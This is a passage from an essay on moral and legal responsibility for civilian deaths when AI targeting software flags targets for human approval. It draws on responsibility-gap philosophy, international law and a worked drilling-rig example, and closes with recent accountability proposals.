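If the score counted as the decision, those who produced it would have to answer for it as decision-makers. In the SCHUFA case, that was the credit agency. In a headquarters, it would be the staff who ran the program and set its threshold, and perhaps the company that built it. They would need to be able to explain why a particular vehicle scored 85. The officer would still have to verify the target, because that duty comes from having discretion over the attack.

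Two differences make the civilian test too weak for targeting. A borrower refused by an automated system can ask a person to reconsider, so a poor first decision may do only temporary harm. Someone killed in a strike has no such remedy, so meaningful review has to happen before the strike. A credit score also concerns only the applicant, while a strike on a launcher can kill the family living next to it. An officer could check the targeting system's score thoroughly, conclude correctly that the vehicle is a launcher, and still not have considered whether the attack would be lawful.

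## Who answers when the choice was wrong

Suppose an investigator finds that a program, not the officer who approved its proposal, effectively decided on a strike that killed the wrong people. The finding explains why the strike hit them, but a court cannot try the program and the victims' families cannot claim compensation from it. If it would also be unfair to hold any person responsible, there is a responsibility gap. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether such gaps exist.

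### The argument that nobody can fairly answer

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. The operating manual for an ordinary machine describes what the machine will do, so the operator answers for the results of normal use and the manufacturer answers if the machine does something else. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

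Machines that learn do not fit this scheme. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, who then misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. Matthias argues that machines that learn by trial and error will inevitably make mistakes, and that society must either stop using such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

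Matthias does not think a human checker would solve the problem. A program that diagnoses lung cancer is meant for places without a specialist, and if a specialist could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. Targeting software usually has an officer to check it, but armed forces buy it because officers cannot examine everything it examines. Matthias's point therefore still applies to much of what officers approve.

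His argument is weaker for software that stops learning before anyone uses it. GIGA (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, points out that lawyers can in principle review such software before deployment, whereas software that keeps learning may start to break the law without its operators noticing.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender, and he rules out each candidate for responsibility in turn:

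1. A just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise an army treats its enemies "like vermin", and their relatives never learn who killed them and why.
2. The programmers are responsible only if they were negligent. They may have warned buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a weapon that learns will make choices they could not predict. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
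3. Commanders answer for artillery shells that land off target because they accept that risk when they fire. But the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less the commander's orders determine what it does. At some point it becomes unfair to hold the commander responsible.
4. The machine could be responsible only if people could punish it. Damaging it or switching it off would not count as punishment unless it could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling.
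5. That leaves nobody, so it is wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own choices that their commanders do not fully control them, but who understand too little to deserve punishment. An army could still blame the commander, but it would risk punishing someone for acts outside their control.

Sparrow thinks that human approval would avoid the dilemma in the short to medium term, but that the speed of combat and the danger of jamming will push militaries to remove it. A version of the problem arises even when a person approves each attack. A fighter pilot may depend on software that marks each aircraft on a display as friend or enemy. If a mark is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot can fairly be held responsible for the attack.

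The third step is the most doubtful. Sparrow accepts that the weapons of 2007 were similar enough to artillery for their commanders to answer for them. A Harpy searching for radars is still much closer to artillery than to an aircraft that kills prisoners for reasons of its own.

### Answering for the risk

Like Köhler, who calls it reckless to release an unpredictable armed robot, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich holds people responsible for the risks they take. By his definition, commanders control an outcome if it would happen in all relevantly similar situations in which they gave a certain order, and would not happen without that order. A commander who sends a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets does not control whether it bombs a particular truck, because in slightly different circumstances it would bomb another truck or none. But the commander does control whether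 there is a risk that the drone will bomb something.

Himmelreich compares this to a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. The killer does not control which captive dies but is plainly responsible. People can also take a risk for good reasons. In another example, the leader of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger die. The leader must explain the decision, and perhaps apologise, even if it was the right one.

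This largely answers Sparrow's worry about unfairness, since asking commanders to explain a risk they chose to take does not punish them for the machine's choices. How much blame they deserve still depends on how large the risk was, what they knew about it and what they did to reduce it. The reply works less well for an approving officer who does not know there is a risk. An officer misled into thinking that analysts checked every target controls whether the strike goes ahead, but may have no reason to expect a mistake.

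Other replies rely on military rank. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the chain of command can settle who is responsible for what autonomous weapons do. Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. That would give victims' families a named person to hold responsible, and it might make a general think harder before deploying the weapon. But volunteering to take the blame does not make anyone guilty, and a criminal court could not convict the general on that basis.

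### When people want someone punished

Even if a general explains the decision and the state pays compensation, the victims' families may want to see someone punished. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, describes what happens when people look for someone to punish and nobody deserves it. He writes about everyday robots such as self-driving cars and sets military cases aside, but most of his reasoning applies to both.

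Danaher cites psychological evidence that people want to punish wrongdoers in proportion to their guilt, but a robot lacks the mental states that guilt requires. Its programmers usually did not intend the harm, and were not reckless about behaviour they had no reason to expect. Any blame they deserve is spread across a large team, so no one's share matches the seriousness of a death. Compensating victims is easier, because the law can make a company pay even if it was not at fault, or set up an insurance fund. Punishing someone who was not at fault would defeat the purpose of retribution.

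Someone who believes in punishing only the guilty could reply that nothing is missing, since no guilty person has escaped punishment. Danaher accepts this but warns that the unsatisfied desire to punish can still do harm, because people may lose faith in the courts or find a scapegoat. After an air strike, the approving officer is an obvious scapegoat because the officer's name is on the approval.

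### The person nearest the machine

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest operator of an automated system takes the blame for a failure that they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the plant's filters. Newspapers still blamed the accident mainly on human error.

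Another case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was looking down. The car's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's factory-installed automatic braking. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Elish writes about how the public assigns blame, not about legal liability, and she does not claim that the operators made no mistakes. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Newspapers blamed the computer, but by the time they reported the overdoses, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. An approving officer is therefore most exposed to blame in the first days after a strike, before anyone outside the military has examined the software.

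Commanders can also shift blame onto the machine. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, thinks the most pressing ethical risk is that commanders will use AI as a pretext for giving up their responsibility for judgement. "The machine decided" is a tempting excuse because software may well have picked the target, but that does not identify who let it do so without a proper check.

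Blaming a lieutenant who pressed a button or a program that mislabelled a building can protect the superiors who set the pace, cut the staff or bought the system, because the public then pays less attention to them. If investigators find that the software in effect made the decision, they should therefore look harder at those superiors.

### What the law requires

A strike is easiest to attribute to the state. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the main rules in its *Report on the work of its fifty-third session* (2001). A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ, including the armed forces, is an act of the state. Under Article 7, this remains true when soldiers acting in their official capacity exceed their authority or disobey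 instructions.

These rules apply whichever device the soldiers used. The soldiers who launch a drone or approve its targets belong to a state organ, even though the drone itself is not one, so the state cannot escape responsibility by showing that software chose the target. It could try to plead *force majeure*, meaning that an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to comply. Article 23 excludes this plea if the situation is due even partly to the state's own conduct, or if the state assumed the risk. A state that deploys software it knows to be fallible would have great difficulty showing that neither exception applies.

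Attributing a strike to a state does not make it unlawful, however, because a state can take the precautions Article 57 requires and still kill the wrong people. Nobody goes to prison because of a finding against a state, either.

Criminal guilt depends on what an individual intended and knew. The Rome Statute governs the International Criminal Court, which the United States, Russia and Israel have not joined. Article 30 of the statute requires both intent and knowledge for guilt, unless another rule provides otherwise. For a consequence such as a death, the person must have meant to cause it or been aware that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events", which the court's judges have interpreted as virtual certainty.

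Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes guilt if it removes the required intent or knowledge. An officer who trusted a "launcher" label did not intend to attack civilians and did not know that the people there were civilians. The article does not require the mistake to be reasonable, so careless trust in software can be a defence.

Some other rules require less. In the *Galić* case, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the crime of wilfully attacking civilians, though negligence was not. National military law can also punish neglect of duty, but armed forces often impose only internal discipline. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 service members and charged none of them with a crime. General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command, said the attack was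 not a war crime because it was unintentional.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, on command responsibility, makes military commanders liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes, failed to control their forces properly, and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes. "Should have known" is easier to prove than intent, but the article applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. Because a machine cannot commit a crime and the officer who believed the label did not commit one, a commander who ran a careless approval process may have been negligent but is not liable under Article 28. A commander who personally intended an attack on civilians could still be guilty directly.

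Danaher considers a new rule that would make the makers of robots answer for them as commanders answer for their troops. He warns that such a rule could be unjust, as many people think command responsibility was in the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita. A US military commission sentenced the Japanese general to death for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although his communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about them.

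### A drilling rig mistaken for a launcher

Suppose one of the vehicles that the launcher program flags is a drilling rig, and a drone kills four civilians who are using it to drill a well. The developer tested the program on pictures of 100 drilling rigs, found that it flagged 30 of them as launchers, and said so in the manual. The commander has read the manual and knows that about 20 rigs are working in the district.

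In the first version of the case, the approval is real. The commander passes on the warning, provides live video and lets officers take as long as they need. The officer watches the rig for ten minutes, sees the crew lift a long pipe, mistakes it for a rocket and approves the strike. In the second version, the approval is nominal. The commander does not pass on the warning and orders the officer to review all 500 vehicles in one shift. The officer approves the strike on the rig within seconds, without opening the picture.

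| Party | Real approval | Nominal approval |
|---|---|---|
| Officer | Made the decision and got it wrong. Blame depends on whether a competent officer would have recognised the rig. The honest mistake rules out guilt under Article 30. | Must explain approving without looking, though the lack of time and warning reduces the blame. Guilt under Article 30 is still unlikely, but military law may punish neglect of duty. |
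| Commander | Took a known risk and did a lot to reduce it. May deserve little blame. | Deserves most of the blame, for knowing the risk and making a proper check impossible. Article 28 probably does not apply, because the officer committed no crime. |
| Developer | Gave a clear warning. Has to justify selling a program with this weakness, but did not cause the officer's misreading of the video. | Much the same, but more blameworthy if it knew that officers would not have time to check. |
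| State | The strike is attributable to it. It may have breached no duty if it did everything feasible. | The strike is attributable to it, and it probably breached its duty to verify the target. |

In the second version, the program was the operative decision-maker in choosing the rig, yet the commander has more to answer for than in the first. The officer still has something to answer for, since nothing prevented the officer from looking at the picture.

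The developer's warning could also matter in a civil court. In the United States, a defence the Supreme Court recognised in 1988 can protect military contractors from lawsuits if they followed reasonably precise, government-approved specifications and warned the government of dangers they knew about but it did not.

The type of approval also affects what the commander could expect. Suppose each of the 20 rigs has a civilian crew and a 30% chance of being flagged, independently of the others. The program will flag about six, and the chance that it flags none is 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.1%. If nobody checks the flags, a drone will almost certainly attack at least one crew. If officers catch nine out of ten errors, each rig has a 3% chance of being attacked, and the chance of at least one attack on a crew is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%.

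A prosecutor could argue that the commander in the second version, unlike the commander in the first, knew civilians would die in the ordinary course of events. The defence would answer that the commander wanted to hit launchers, and knew only that civilians would die at some point in the campaign, not in any particular strike. It is unclear which argument a court would accept. The prosecutor's figure depends on the errors being independent. If all 20 rigs are the same model, the program may flag nearly all of them or none, so the commander could be much less certain that anyone would die.

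### Recent proposals

Some proposals from 2025 and 2026 are meant to ensure, before an attack, that someone will be able to answer for it. The UN expert group's drafts from those years include a human legal assessment. Under its chair's summary of April 2026, quoted by JURIST, states should also use autonomous weapons under a responsible chain of command and ensure that their effects "can be adequately anticipated and controlled". A commander who knew about the drilling rigs and removed the check would have trouble meeting that standard. But the summary sets no penalty, and it might not cover software that proposes targets to an officer, because it concerns autonomous weapons.

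GIGA calls for binding bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and for technical standards that would make a system's reasoning understandable to its operators. A ban on weapons that keep learning in the field would directly address the machines that worried Matthias. Explanations could also help the officer. If the screen had shown that the program flagged the rig because it was a long vehicle with tubes on top, an officer with time to think might have considered what else fits that description.

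Other proposals concern what happens after a strike. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* (2026) calls for mandatory disclosure about the algorithm in reviews of strikes, independent investigations with binding access to evidence, and liability under a treaty for civilian harm caused by AI. In the drilling rig case, disclosure could reveal the developer's test results, the warning in the manual and the few seconds the officer took. That evidence would make it harder to blame only the officer or only the program.

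The investigations are modeled on those in civil aviation, where the purpose of an inquiry under international rules is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. Witnesses may speak more freely under such rules, but a court or a military authority would still have to decide whether to punish anyone. None of these proposals would clearly make it an international crime to run a careless approval process, so the commander in the second version might still escape conviction.

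Liability under a treaty could at least help the families, especially if they did not have to prove fault. But limiting it to harm "caused by AI" would be difficult. Months after the strike on the school in Minab, officials and reporters still disagreed about whether AI had contributed, and a state could avoid paying by blaming an analyst or an old database. A duty to compensate civilians for every mistaken strike, whatever technology the force used, would remove the incentive to deny AI's role.
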